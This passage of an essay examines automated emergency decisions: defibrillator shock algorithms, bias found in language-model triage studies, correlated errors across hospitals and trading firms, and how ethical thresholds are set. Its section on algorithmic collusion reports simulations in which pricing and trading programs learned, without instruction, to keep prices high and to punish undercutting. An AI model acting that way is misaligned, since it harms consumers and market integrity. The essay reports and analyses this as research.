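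Waiting also does little harm if the delay is matched to the danger. If survival falls by 10 percentage points a minute, a 12-second wait lowers it by about 2 points, and only in patients who have no circulation and whose rhythm doesn't correct itself. The delayed group waited 12 seconds or more only at heart rates below 250 beats a minute. An ICD uses the delay to record more heartbeats before it acts, whereas a pause in trading on an exchange gives people time to think.

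The reason fewer patients died is less clear. Pacing can speed up an arrhythmia, and the American College of Cardiology said pacing itself might do harm. But Leong and colleagues cite a later analysis of five trials, including MADIT-RIT, in which neither inappropriate shocks nor inappropriate pacing was independently associated with death. Only a first appropriate shock was, probably because it is a sign that the heart is getting worse. With 34 deaths in one group and 16 in another, chance may have exaggerated the benefit. The American College of Cardiology called the results "hypothesis generating".

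Later evidence supports longer waits. In the ADVANCE III trial, patients whose ICDs required 30 of 40 fast intervals had fewer inappropriate shocks than those whose ICDs required 18 of 24, and did not faint more often, according to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*. The longer setting adds only 3.6 seconds at 200 beats a minute. Meta-analyses of the randomized trials also found lower mortality with longer waits. The evidence that waiting is safe is therefore strong, even if it improves survival less than MADIT-RIT suggested.

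### From the trial to the clinic

In an editorial published with the trial, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff advised doctors to wait for certainty before treating. He accepted that this would lead to "systematic underdetection of some important arrhythmias" but expected better survival overall, as Stuart reported in *AHA: Patients benefit with changes in ICD programming*. In 2015 an international group of heart rhythm societies recommended longer waits before treatment and, for patients who had not yet had a dangerous arrhythmia, a minimum heart rate for treatment of 185 to 200 beats a minute.

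The best available data suggest that this approach is not widely adopted in Western practice, although *Impact of Statement-Concordant Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Programming on Therapy Reduction* (Koya, Temma and colleagues, 2025) says it is. Saleh, Arnold and colleagues, in *Contemporary adherence to therapy restrictive implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming*, examined 1,815 ICDs implanted in Europe from 2018 to 2022 and found that 68.7% did not meet the standard. Most of these patients therefore had settings that made unnecessary treatment more likely, six years or more after the trial.

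### Inappropriate shocks and missed arrhythmias

*Safety and Efficacy of the Novel OmniaSecure Defibrillation Lead Through Long-Term Follow-Up* (Crossley, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2.7% of patients received an inappropriate shock within one year. Within three years, 5.9% had received an inappropriate shock and 11.0% an appropriate one. Most of the inappropriate shocks were triggered by fast heart rhythms that began in the upper chambers.

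The Aurora's lead lies under the breastbone, outside the heart. This avoids the complications of a wire in a vein but makes it easier for the device to pick up other electrical signals. Boersma and colleagues found that 7.1% of patients had an inappropriate shock in the first year and 5.9% had an appropriate one. These patients were younger and healthier than most people with ICDs, so they probably needed fewer shocks.

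Nobody has a comparable rate for missed arrhythmias, because hospitals rarely check an ICD after its owner dies. *When ICDs Do Not Deliver* (Monkhouse et al., 2026) collects the available evidence. In one trial with 1,820 patients, researchers checked the devices of 24 who had died suddenly and found that six had responded unsatisfactorily. That is at least one in 300 of all patients in the trial. At Barts Heart Centre in London, a review in 2020 found no missed arrhythmias in 849 patients, but checks after death later found them in 6 of 21. Doctors mostly check devices when they suspect a problem, so these figures probably overstate the rate among deaths in general. A dying heart can also go into VF, so a missed arrhythmia is not always the cause of death.

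Thøgersen and colleagues studied ten patients whose ICDs worked normally but failed to treat VF in time. In nine, the rhythm did not meet the programmed criteria. Seven of these nine had thresholds that followed the general recommendations but that no published trial had tested on their manufacturer's devices. The 66-year-old's threshold was 190 beats a minute. His manufacturer's devices had been tested at 180, and at that setting he would have received the shock.

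Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020) defended the recommendations in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*. They revised some settings but argued that randomized trials should count for more than individual cases. They pointed out that an ICD that fails to treat VF leaves a detailed record, while patients who avoid an unnecessary shock never find out.

This is a good argument for waiting in general, because MADIT-RIT counted every death, including any caused by a missed arrhythmia, and fewer patients died in the groups that waited. But the argument does not address the objection of Thøgersen and colleagues to applying settings tested on one manufacturer's devices to another's. Monkhouse and colleagues add that studies of how well ICDs classify rhythms rely mostly on survivors. One such study found that a widely used algorithm recognized 98.6% of VT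 episodes. Another, which had more information for checking the rhythm, found 90%, a miss rate about seven times as high.

### External defibrillators and the bystander's button

An automated external defibrillator (AED), the kind found in train stations and offices, analyzes the heart's rhythm through pads on the chest. If a semi-automatic AED detects ventricular fibrillation (VF), it tells the bystander to press a button to deliver a shock. A fully automatic one gives a warning and then delivers the shock itself.

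A semi-automatic AED requires a bystander to press a button before it delivers a shock, but the bystander usually cannot judge whether the patient's heart rhythm needs one. The bystander can check whether anyone is touching the patient, which the AED cannot detect. The button therefore protects people nearby but does little to correct the machine's diagnosis.

To compare the two types, Beckers and colleagues had 236 first-year medical students each use one on a mannequin in their first weeks at university and again after a 15-minute lecture.

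| | Semi-automatic | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to shock, before the lecture | 77.5 seconds | 85.2 seconds |
| Average time to shock, after the lecture | 55.0 seconds | 59.6 seconds |
| Shock delivered safely, before the lecture | 92.4% | 95.8% |
| Shock delivered safely, after the lecture | 95.8% | 97.5% |

The button did not slow the students down or make the shock noticeably safer. The automatic model was slower, and its three extra seconds of built-in delay explain only part of the difference. After the lecture, three of the 118 students with the automatic model looked for a shock button, pressed the wrong one and switched the device off. A delay of five seconds lowers survival by about one percentage point, but a patient whose AED is off gets no shock. Clearer voice instructions might keep users from switching the device off. Real bystanders under stress may also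 hesitate over a button more than students do with a mannequin.

AEDs also make mistakes. *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes a man in cardiac arrest whose AED gave a shock for the wrong rhythm. The device's threshold for VF was 0.08 millivolts, lower than in other AEDs. A higher threshold would have prevented this error but would also miss more cases of weak VF.

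Expert review would not necessarily improve the decisions of an automated external defibrillator (AED). In a pilot study by Betzer and Lyngby, in *Meeting abstracts from the first European Emergency Medical Services congress (EMS2016)*, 14 Danish ambulance staff were right in 93% of cases about whether a heart rhythm needed a shock. An AED was right about all 20 rhythms and took about as long.

### The oversight that remains

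Before an ICD goes on sale, regulators review how it performed in trials. In the Aurora's main trial, 9.8% of patients had an inappropriate shock within a year. The manufacturer, Medtronic, then added software to filter out signals from the upper chambers. Boersma and colleagues found a rate of 7.1% in a registry of patients with the new version. Such registries are important because software can change after the main trial.

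Doctors can adjust the ICD's settings at any time, and its recordings help them decide how. But the device has limited memory, so recordings of new episodes can overwrite the recording of the one that killed the patient. Monkhouse and colleagues want hospitals to check every ICD after the patient dies, preferably within 24 to 48 hours, much as investigators recover an aircraft's black box.

Many ICDs also send data to a clinic, but staff may not be watching it. A 62-year-old man in Thøgersen and colleagues' study died in his bedroom after his ICD sent an alert about a possible lead fault. The recordings show a fast rhythm that went untreated and turned into VF over 46 minutes. An ambulance could probably have reached him in that time if someone had recognized the danger.

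When a fault affects a whole model, the manufacturer can recall it. In 2023 Medtronic recalled 348,616 devices that might fail to deliver a full shock, after 28 complaints and 22 injuries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *About 350K Medtronic defibrillators recalled*. It advised doctors to reprogram the devices and not to replace them as a precaution, because replacement requires surgery. Nobody had reported a death, but this is only partly reassuring because few ICDs are checked after a patient dies. Two cardiologists quoted in RAPS's *Experts call for data transparency* objected that the decision to keep using these models relied mainly on the manufacturer's analysis of its own data.

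Staff can temporarily stop treatment from many implantable cardioverter-defibrillators (ICDs) by placing a magnet over them, for example when a damaged lead causes repeated shocks. Patients can also ask a doctor to switch the device off, and some do near the end of life. This choice is part of the consent that makes advance authorization acceptable.

*Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* proposes a phone app that asks patients to confirm treatment. A patient who can answer is conscious, so blood is still reaching the brain, which heart rate alone does not show. The app would have to treat no answer as permission, because a patient in ventricular fibrillation cannot respond.

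### Whether AI could have the same freedom

Defibrillators can act alone because their task is narrow, the signal is usually clear, and doctors can measure many of the devices' errors and know roughly how much harm a delay causes. The table applies these conditions to two uses of AI from the previous section.

| | Defibrillator | Sending an ambulance when software detects a cardiac arrest | Starting antibiotics when a sepsis score is high |
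|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Shock or wait | Send or wait | Choose a drug and dose, often with other treatment |
| Signal | Electrical activity of the heart | A caller's description | Vital signs and tests, often incomplete |
| Measuring errors | From recordings, if someone checks them | From what the crew finds | Difficult, because definitions of sepsis differ |
| Cost of delay | About 10 points of survival a minute | Similar | Varies between patients, usually over hours |
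| Harm from acting needlessly | Pain, anxiety, occasionally a new arrhythmia | One less ambulance for others | Side effects and gut infections |

Automatic ambulance dispatch fits the model of the implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) fairly well. Its signal is weaker than an ICD's, but a dispatcher can call the ambulance back, so the software can act on less certain evidence. Automatic sepsis treatment fits the model badly, and it is less needed because a nurse usually has time to examine the patient.

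Even where AI meets these conditions, the history of the ICD suggests that hospitals should test different thresholds and delays in randomized trials that count deaths, because a system can diagnose correctly and still treat too often. Hospitals should repeat the tests when they change the software or use it elsewhere, because a setting that is safe in one place may fail in another. This happened with ICDs from different manufacturers and with the thresholds of the second Epic sepsis model.

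A language model that advises on any emergency has no narrow task, so doctors cannot know in advance what they would be authorizing. A hospital could still let the model take a few specific steps by itself, such as paging the stroke team, and measure the errors for each step separately.

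## Errors shared by many hospitals or trading firms

A hospital can measure how often its own software is wrong, but the risk to a region also depends on whether other hospitals' software makes the same errors at the same time. This is more likely when the hospitals buy from the same supplier. Trading firms that use similar programs and data face the same problem.

### How correlation changes the risk

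Take a triage tool's daily error at one hospital, such as the gap between the number of urgent patients it predicted and the actual number. Let σ² be the variance of this error, a measure of how much it swings from day to day. Suppose n hospitals all have this variance, and the errors at any two of them have a correlation of r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance of the summed errors is nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

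σ² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

Adding hospitals shrinks the second term but not the first. The table gives the result as a multiple of σ².

| Correlation r | 10 sites | 100 sites | 1,000 sites | Independent sites that would do as well as 100 of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.060 | 0.051 | 17 |
| 0.2 | 0.280 | 0.208 | 0.201 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

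With 100 sites and a correlation of 0.2, the variance is about 21 times what it would be if the errors were independent.

Correlation makes errors happen at the same time, without making them more common. Suppose the software at each of 100 hospitals fails on 1% of days, so that one hospital a day has a failure on average. If the failures are independent, ten or more hospitals will have failures on the same day less than once in a million days. If the failures all come from one shared server, all 100 hospitals will be affected together on one day in a hundred. Simultaneous failures are worse because hospitals normally back each other up, for example by taking ambulances from a neighbor in trouble.

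### Why overrides rarely reveal a shared error

A nurse who overrides a bad score may protect that patient, but one hospital seldom sees enough cases to recognize a pattern. Suppose a tool underrates 12% of critically ill patients with a psychiatric history, compared with 6% of other critically ill patients. A hospital that treats 50 patients in the first group each year would see about six underrated instead of three. Even at the 6% rate, it would see six or more by chance in about one year out of 13. Across 200 such hospitals, the tool would underrate about 1,200 of these patients a year instead of 600, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

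Comparing hospitals doesn't reveal a tool's errors if they all use that tool and therefore have similar error rates. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the first Epic Sepsis Model before outside researchers found how many cases it missed.

Shared errors also occur without AI. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, highlights the patients who fared worst in Sax and colleagues' audit of triage under the widely used Emergency Severity Index. Black patients were undertriaged about 19% more often than White patients, and patients who had recently been in intensive care 37% more often than others. Nurses assigned all these triage levels, so human involvement did not prevent the pattern, which may come from the scale, from habits that nurses share, or from both.

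### Language models and stigmatized patients

Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas tested whether language models have similar weaknesses. They used emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, according to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026). They paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival and asked three open-source models which should come first. Only one patient in each pair had later deteriorated, so the researchers could check the answers against what happened. With neutral clinical information, all three models did well above chance.

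The researchers then added a detail to the summary of the patient who would deteriorate, testing 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*). Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused harmful changes with every model and at both hospitals. In the worst case, it turned the model's choice away from the sicker patient in 9.4% of comparisons. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Adding race, language or insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

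Stigmatizing descriptions caused 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harmful changes than neutral ones. But some of these descriptions also differed in their medical facts, so the models may have been responding partly to the facts rather than the tone. For example, one pair contrasted "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today".

The 9.4% figure is not an estimate of the extra mistakes a hospital should expect, because it comes from the worst combination of model and records, and a label on the healthier patient might have moved some choices in the right direction. The models compared two patients at a time, whereas a nurse must sort a whole waiting room. No nurse reviewed the answers, and no patient's care depended on them. The study therefore cannot show how often such a model would delay treatment in practice, or how often staff would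 notice.

Buying from different suppliers does not necessarily remove a shared error. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI the same case of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, changing only the patient's age and gender. Each model ran each version 30 times. Google's model sent the young man to the emergency room in 7 runs and the young woman in none. Anthropic's model sent the man in 29 runs and the woman in 2, and OpenAI's sent the man in 20 and the woman in 2. The difference disappeared at age 65.

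The models tended to diagnose young women with a form of raised pressure in the skull that is more common at their age, and then recommended a routine appointment. For men, they still considered a tumor possible. The diagnosis was a reasonable guess, but it should not have determined how urgently the patient needed an examination. Wong tested only one set of symptoms, so the size of the gap between women and men may differ for other complaints.

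Teams of models can also share an error. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes an experiment by Wang, Wang and Yang with five language models, each arranged in four kinds of team. Adding the word "Black" to otherwise identical emergency cases made the team's decision more urgent in 57 of 60 runs and left it unchanged in the other three. This may not contradict Jarrett and colleagues, because giving higher priority to a patient who is about to deteriorate would not count as harmful in their study.

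### Crowded trades

In trading, firms can cause harm together even if each program works as intended. Suppose ten funds hold the same shares, and each has a rule to sell $100 million of them if the price falls 3%. If a sale of that size lowers the price by 0.2%, one fund can safely follow the rule. If all ten follow it at once, they sell $1 billion and push the price down by roughly another 2%, which may trigger other funds' rules to sell after a 5% fall. Every order can pass its own firm's pre-trade controls, because no firm knows what the other nine are about to do.

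Traders call it crowding when many firms make similar trades at once. This can happen because firms buy the same data, use the same model supplier or have similar risk limits. Trading programs also respond to each other, because one program's sales are part of the price data that others use. In the 2010 flash crash, one program sold faster in response to trading that came largely from other programs.

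Crowding caused heavy losses long before language models existed. In August 2007, many hedge funds that chose shares by computer lost money at the same time, while the main stock indexes moved little. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of this type and found that it lost nearly 7% in three days and regained most of that on the fourth. They suggest that one or more large funds sold quickly, which moved prices against everyone with similar holdings. They inferred this from prices because they had no access to the funds' trading records.

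AI could make such episodes rarer or more common. In simulated markets, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models priced an asset close to its fundamental value and were less prone to bubbles than people, but their strategies also varied less. The formula shows how this loss of variety can outweigh greater accuracy. If 100 firms switch to models that halve the variance of each firm's error but raise the correlation from 0.2 to 0.6, the variance of the average error rises from 0.208σ² to 0.302σ². Each firm would be right to switch, but the market would become less stable.

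### Programs that learn to collude

Programs may also learn to keep prices high together. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated competing sellers that set prices by Q-learning. A Q-learning program estimates the long-run profit from each possible price, updates the estimate after every round and sometimes tries a price at random. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate. With two sellers, they typically earned most of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, the other cut its price too, which made undercutting unprofitable, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

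*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports a similar result for trading. In its simulations, programs with private information learned to trade on it less aggressively than competition would normally require, which raised their profits and made prices less informative. Sometimes the programs did this by punishing aggressive trading. In other cases, a shared flaw in how they learned led them to make the same profitable error, as each stopped trying aggressive trades after a few unlucky losses.

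Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) argue in *Artificial Collusion* that the Q-learning results give no immediate reason for alarm. The programs need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn in a market that stays the same, whereas real markets have changing conditions and new competitors. A seller that changes its price once a day would need more than 1,300 years to complete 500,000 rounds. This objection is weaker for trading, where a program that updates its price 100 times a second would complete them in about 83 minutes, although market conditions can change considerably in that time. Whether trading programs have colluded in this way in a real market remains an open question.

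### Warnings from central banks

Most official statements about AI and correlated trading describe what could happen. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned that firms with similar models and data might take similar positions and make selloffs worse. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading* adds that the Bank also saw ways AI could reduce herding, through better risk management and more personalized strategies.

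In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, identified market correlations and dependence on outside suppliers as vulnerabilities. In October 2025, it examined how authorities could monitor them. That month, Jonathan Hall, a member of a Bank of England committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk yet from AI in financial markets, according to Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

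In April, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, gave a similar assessment in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), but expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly. By June, a survey had found that 52% of finance firms were using agentic AI, which can carry out a series of actions by itself (Seers, 2026). But in *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden said that trading firms mostly used it for lower-risk work such as research. She warned that agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis.

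In November, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). His change of emphasis in 13 months reflects concern about what firms may soon do, not a known crash caused by AI agents.

Failures at a shared supplier have already happened. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world, including at banks and hospitals. Wealth Professional's *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* puts the losses at about $5.4 billion. The update did not involve AI, but an AI supplier used by many firms could fail in the same way. The European Central Bank warns of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026).

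### Remedies and their costs

Subgroup monitoring means checking error rates separately for different kinds of patients, ideally with data from many hospitals. Ashour and El-Banna want such checks before hospitals use AI triage routinely. Combining data requires hospitals to share sensitive information, and checking many groups produces false alarms. If a hospital network tests 40 groups at the usual 5% significance level, about two will look worse by chance. Monitoring only group averages can also miss unequal treatment, so hospitals should rerun old cases with one detail changed, as Jarrett and colleagues did. This costs little and puts no patient at risk.

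When one hospital finds an error and shares an incident report, others can avoid the same error. Staff need time to write and read the reports, and organizations may fear lawsuits or, in trading, revealing their strategies to competitors. A regulator can remove names before passing reports on. But reports take days or weeks, so they can prevent future crowded selloffs but can't help stop one already under way. For that, Breeden raises the possibility of market-wide safeguards that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

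Limits on supplier concentration would reduce the number of firms that one failure can affect. The UK has chosen oversight instead of a cap. Its Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party, which allows financial regulators to supervise that supplier. Parliament's Treasury Committee wanted the major AI and cloud companies designated by the end of 2026, but Breeden confirmed in her April letter that the Treasury had not yet designated any. A strict cap could force some firms to use a less secure or less accurate supplier. It could also achieve little if two suppliers build on the same model or rent the same data center.

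Using different models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose 100 hospitals use one model, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. If half switch to another model, and the correlation between the two groups is 0.2, the variance of the average error falls by a third. If the correlation between the groups is 0.5, it falls by only 8%. Wong's results suggest that the correlation between different models may sometimes be high. Hospitals would also have to test two models instead of one. If the second is less accurate, patients at half the hospitals would get worse triage every day in exchange for protection against rare failures that affect many hospitals at once.

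In a staged roll-out, a few sites receive new software first. They need about 30,000 visits to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of an error that affects one visit in 10,000. Five departments that each see 200 patients a day would reach that number in a month, and staff would still have to recognize the error. Meanwhile, patients elsewhere would wait for any improvement. Security updates often cannot wait that long, because attackers can study a published fix to find the weakness it repairs, as Breeden points out.

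A staged roll-out works less well against crowding, which may appear only once many firms use similar programs. Simulations can test for crowding earlier. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, announced *Project Logos*, a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. The project is meant to show what makes the models behave alike, whether this amplifies stress, and which interventions change it. The simulation can include far more agents than firms now use, but its results will depend on how closely those agents resemble the programs that firms eventually adopt.

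## Ethical choices made before the emergency

People settle the ethical questions in time-critical decisions beforehand, when they choose what a system should predict, the threshold at which it acts and what happens if nobody intervenes. A triage nurse with three minutes per patient has no time to work out how much worse it is to miss a heart attack than to fill a bed needlessly, and nobody can weigh other investors' losses in the microseconds before a trading program sends an order.

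These choices are easy to overlook because they look technical. Meyer (2024) describes algorithmic decision support as the product of many human decisions, most of them unstated, from whether to use it to what staff do with its output. Santoro argues in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?* that late intervention is often too slow and inconsistent to be a safeguard, and that designers should build the cues people rely on into the system. This works for cues that somebody can foresee and record, but it would not help the patient in the earlier example whose grey, sweating appearance was the only warning.

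### The triage threshold

Suppose software estimates that a patient has a probability p of being critically ill, and staff must decide whether to escalate, meaning to treat the patient as urgent. Let O be the cost of escalating someone who did not need it (overtriage), and U the cost of not escalating someone who did (undertriage). Correct decisions add no cost. Escalating has an expected cost of (1 − p)O, and not escalating has an expected cost of pU. Escalation is better when pU > (1 − p)O, that is, when

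p > O / (O + U)

If undertriage is 19 times worse than overtriage, the threshold for escalating a patient is a risk of 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. Among 100 patients who each have a 5% risk, escalating everyone causes 95 needless escalations, and escalating no one causes five misses. Both choices do the same total harm because each miss is 19 times as bad as a needless escalation.

Anyone who knows a threshold can also use the formula in reverse to calculate the value judgment behind it. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a doctor who orders a biopsy when the risk of aggressive prostate cancer exceeds 10%. That doctor is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Vickers and colleagues add that nobody can use a model to make decisions without a threshold. A hospital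 that acts on a risk score has therefore adopted such a ratio, even if its staff have never discussed it.

Sometimes a statistical rule accidentally sets the ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm. The Score for Emergency Risk Prediction (SERP), developed in Singapore, estimates a patient's risk of death from age, vital signs and cancer history. In *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools*, Nord-Bronzyk, Savulescu and colleagues (2025) report that SERP's proposed threshold, 26 points out of 59, maximizes sensitivity and specificity. If this means the highest sum of the two, as it usually does, the implied ratio depends only on how common death is. A miss counts as 49 times worse than a false alarm where 2% of patients die, but 19 times worse where 5% die, even though a missed patient matters just as much in a hospital with sicker patients.

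*Reducing Emergency Diagnostic Uncertainty with TRACE* (Samadian, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that explicitly includes harm in its calculation. The tool finds similar past patients, multiplies the frequency of each diagnosis among them by an urgency score, and ranks the diagnoses by the result. If a blood clot in the lung has a probability of 10% and an urgency of 9, while anxiety has a probability of 60% and an urgency of 1, the clot ranks first, with 0.9 against 0.6. If the clot's urgency were 5, it would rank second. Samadian and colleagues used software to derive the urgency scores from the wording of diagnosis codes, and they acknowledge that the scores are only approximate. The method makes the value judgment visible, but a hospital would still need people to set the scores.

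### Who may set the ratio

For a biopsy, the doctor and patient can decide together how to weigh the harm of a missed cancer against that of an unnecessary procedure, since the same patient bears both. In triage, the two harms fall on different people. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues point out that a patient rated too low suffers from the delay, while rating a patient too high harms the others who are crowded out. A patient who could choose their own threshold for being rated urgent would have good reason to set it close to zero.

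A trading firm has the opposite incentive. Suppose needlessly shutting down a program costs the firm $20,000 in lost profit, and leaving a faulty program running costs it $980,000. By the same formula, the firm should stop the program when the probability of a fault exceeds 2%. If the fault would also cost other investors $1 million, the right threshold is 1%, so a firm that counts only its own losses will wait too long.

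Therefore, neither the patient nor the firm should set the ratio alone. A software developer is also a poor choice, because the cost of overtriage depends on how many beds and staff a hospital has. Clinicians know their hospital's capacity, but they have no special authority to decide how much one patient's safety is worth compared with another's. Santoro calls such trade-offs policy choices that require democratic accountability. A workable approach would have legislatures rule out certain grounds, such as disability, and have each hospital set its ratio with clinicians and patient representatives, then publish it. For similar reasons, ESMA expects several departments to agree on a trading firm's hard limits.

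### How crowding changes the threshold

An extra escalation does little harm when beds are free and much more when they are full. If crowding makes overtriage four times as harmful and nothing else changes, undertriage is 4.75 times as bad as overtriage instead of 19 times, and the threshold rises from 5% to about 17%. But crowding also harms patients who are rated too low, because they wait longer. If both harms quadruple, the threshold stays at 5%. A hospital therefore has to know that crowding has increased the harm of overtriage more than the harm of undertriage before it raises the threshold.

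Ignoring crowding can defeat the purpose of triage, because a high-urgency rating is of little use when too many patients have one. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026) simulated an outpatient clinic where software upgraded about 30% of patients. The high-urgency group grew from 36 to about 178 patients, nearly half the clinic. Its average wait rose from 1.1 minutes under fixed rules to 52.2 minutes, longer than the 31.8 minutes expected if patients were seen in order of arrival. These averages do not describe the same people, since the larger group included many patients whom the fixed rules had rated as less urgent.

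False alarms can also hurt the patients a tool is meant to help. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) models software that moves brain scans of patients with a suspected blocked artery to the front of the radiologist's queue. At the setting that saves these patients the most time, patients with bleeding around the brain wait up to about 15 minutes longer. With more false alarms, the time saved shrinks and the delay for patients with bleeding grows to about 50 minutes.

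The planned use of SERP raises the same issue. Singapore's nurses sort patients into four categories. Under one plan, a score of 26 or more would be a reason to move a patient up one category and a lower score a reason to move them down one, but the nurse would make the final decision. A more cautious plan would only move patients up. In past records, the two-way plan predicted deaths within 30 days slightly better than the cautious plan (AUC 0.828 versus 0.812), and both did better than the existing scale (0.722). The cautious plan put more patients in the top category. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues favor the two-way plan because they expect the cautious plan to worsen crowding and harm the patients it displaces.

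Caution towards one patient can endanger another, but a small difference in AUC is not enough to decide between the two-way plan and the cautious plan. Suppose that for every 1,000 patients, the two-way plan avoids 50 needless escalations but misses two more critically ill people. If a miss is 19 times worse than a needless escalation, the two misses count as 38 escalations, and the two-way plan is better. If it is 30 times worse, they count as 60, and the cautious plan is better.

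Better judgment can reduce both errors. *Optimal approach to improving trauma triage decisions* estimated that helping doctors distinguish severe injuries from minor ones would cost $62,799 for each additional year of healthy life, and that also persuading them to lower their threshold would cost $104,975 for each further year.

### When there is not enough care for everyone

In ordinary triage, everyone eventually gets treatment and the sickest usually go first. This stops working when some patients will die waiting. Suppose an intensive care unit has one free bed and three patients need it. Ben uses a wheelchair, which does not affect his chances. (The patients and figures are invented.)

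| Patient | Age | Survival without the bed | Survival with the bed | Gain | Years left if the patient survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 | 50% | 90% | 40 points | 8 |
| Ben | 60 | 20% | 70% | 50 points | 22 |
| Clara | 25 | 5% | 40% | 35 points | 58 |

| Principle | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives (largest gain in survival) | Ben | Anna | Clara |
| Save the most years of life | Clara | Ben | Anna |
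| Help the worst off (lowest survival without the bed) | Clara | Ben | Anna |
| Prefer the best chance of survival with treatment | Anna | Ben | Clara |
| Equal chances | A lottery gives each patient one chance in three | | |

Saving the most lives counts each person's survival equally, and most disaster plans give it great weight. Critics object that people with poor prospects always lose, and that poverty or inadequate earlier care may have caused those prospects. Helping the worst off responds to the greatest need, but in this example, always choosing the patient in Clara's position leads to about one more death in every seven such decisions than choosing the patient in Ben's.

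The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that the number of people saved should not decide whom to save, because each person loses only their own life. He would give everyone an equal chance. A lottery here leads to about one extra death in every 12 decisions. It makes most sense when patients' prospects are so similar that doctors can't reliably rank them. Treating people in order of arrival favors those who live near a hospital or have a car, even though it may look like a lottery.

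Counting years of life puts Anna last because of her age. Supporters say she has already had the years that Clara stands to lose, but opponents think this treats an old person's life as worth less. If the hospital also multiplied each patient's remaining years by a quality-of-life score, Ben's wheelchair could count against him even though he benefits most from the bed. Banning such scores protects Ben, but it doesn't help someone whose disability lowers their chance of survival.

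Germany tried to settle these questions by law. From December 2022, doctors facing a shortage of intensive care caused by an infectious disease could consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival, according to the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2025). They could not consider age, disability or frailty. Two experienced doctors generally had to agree, and they could not take a bed from one patient to give it to another. In the example, the survival criterion probably favors Anna, but Clara would have kept the bed if she had arrived an hour earlier and already had it.

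In November 2025 Germany's Constitutional Court struck the law down, finding that it restricted doctors' freedom to practice their profession and that the federal parliament had no power to pass it. The court did not decide whether the criteria were acceptable. The medical association in Bremen welcomed the decision in *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025). Two days later, in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), Germany's federal and state disability commissioners called on the states to agree on uniform protection. A 2021 ruling still obliges lawmakers to protect disabled people in a shortage, so they cannot leave everything to doctors.

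The same risk score can serve opposite principles. A high risk of death moves a patient forward in ordinary triage but may move the patient back in a severe shortage. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues warn that the second use can hide prediction errors. If software wrongly predicts that a patient will die and doctors withhold a bed, the patient may die for lack of it, and the record will appear to confirm the prediction.

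### When the patient cannot consent

Doctors normally need a patient's consent, which an unconscious person cannot give. The usual rule is that doctors may provide urgent treatment if they cannot reach anyone entitled to decide for the patient and have no reason to think the patient would refuse. They should do only what cannot wait, and ask the patient about the rest later. The rule rests on the assumption that most people would agree if asked, so it does not cover someone who has validly refused the treatment in advance. A machine can follow such a refusal only if somebody has given it the information, so a public defibrillator will advise a shock even if the patient has signed a document declining resuscitation.

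In triage, a patient can refuse treatment but cannot opt out of being ranked, because each patient's rank affects everyone else's place in the queue. The ranking rules therefore have to be public and open to challenge, to make up for some of the missing consent.

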